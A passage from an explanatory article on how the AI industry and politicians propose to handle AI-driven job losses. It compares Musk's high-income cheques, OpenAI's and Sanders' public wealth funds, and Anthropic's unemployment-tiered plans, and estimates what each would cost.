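Musk, who reposted Bezos with the word "Bravo", wants people who lose their jobs to get something much more generous than a tax cut. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes him as saying that a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by federal cheque, is "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI".

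In his statement, Musk doesn't specify an amount. If "high" meant $52,000 a year, the Amazon worker's pay, the cheques would cost $14 trillion, more than two and a half times what the federal government collects now. If the government kept collecting the same share of GDP, the economy would have to be about four times as large to cover the cheques and all other federal spending without borrowing.

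Musk thinks AI will make the country rich enough, and predicts that there will be no poverty and no need to save. He may be right in the long run, but even at 10% growth a year, several times the usual rate, the economy would take about 15 years to grow that much. People who lost their jobs would need help before then.

### Altman's shares in AI

Altman used to be one of the best-known supporters of UBI. According to The Asia Business Daily, he stepped back from it in an interview on 30 April 2026, arguing that cash payments would not be enough to deal with inequality and the concentration of wealth. Weeks, a newsletter writer, quoted him as now favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". People would own part of the AI economy, so their income could grow with it.

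OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund earlier that month that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* noted that OpenAI didn't explain how to finance the fund, leaving that to policymakers and AI companies. OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes on the rich, taxes related to automated labour, and emergency benefits that would start automatically when job losses passed a certain level.

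In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had offered between 1% and 5% of its shares to start the fund. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put the company's value at $850 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $157 for each American adult. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, each adult would receive about $8 a year.

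Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger fund in June. His bill would take half the equity of AI companies and pay Americans a 5% annual dividend. Half of OpenAI would provide about $79 a year for each adult. To pay each adult $12,000 a year, the fund would need $65 trillion of assets, about twice America's GDP. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) pointed out that the bill also covers data centres and robotics, making it hard to decide which companies count. Stan reported that President Trump was also interested in public stakes, though the government had no legal mechanism for taking them.

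Critics doubt OpenAI's motives as well as its numbers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, quoted Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research group, who called OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Weeks worries that private schemes could make citizens dependent on companies. OpenAI can reply that it proposed a public fund, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Korinek and Lockwood offer the stronger defence that a fund owning AI shares works like insurance, paying little if AI falls short of expectations and more if it takes over much of the economy.

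### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic proposes different policies for different levels of unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. At around 5% unemployment, it mainly proposes investment accounts that would give people a share in AI's gains. Children, young adults and workers exposed to AI could draw on these accounts when changing careers. At 10%, it proposes longer and more automatic unemployment insurance. Under the plan, the government would need new ways of redistributing income only if unemployment exceeded historical peaks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income among them, and says the company is less certain about the right answers in that case.

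Dario Amodei is far more worried about jobs than Bezos is, but his company's plan doesn't call for a basic income yet either. If one became necessary, Amodei would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

Waiting would save a lot of money. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be looking for work. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost roughly $205 billion a year, about 6% of the cost of paying every adult the same amount.

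But the unemployment rate is a poor trigger. It leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it doesn't rise when a programmer takes a job at half the old salary. Congress could watch wages and the share of people in work as well. It would also have to set up some policies before they were needed, especially public ownership of AI shares. If the government waited to buy until AI had replaced most workers, the price would already reflect the profits.
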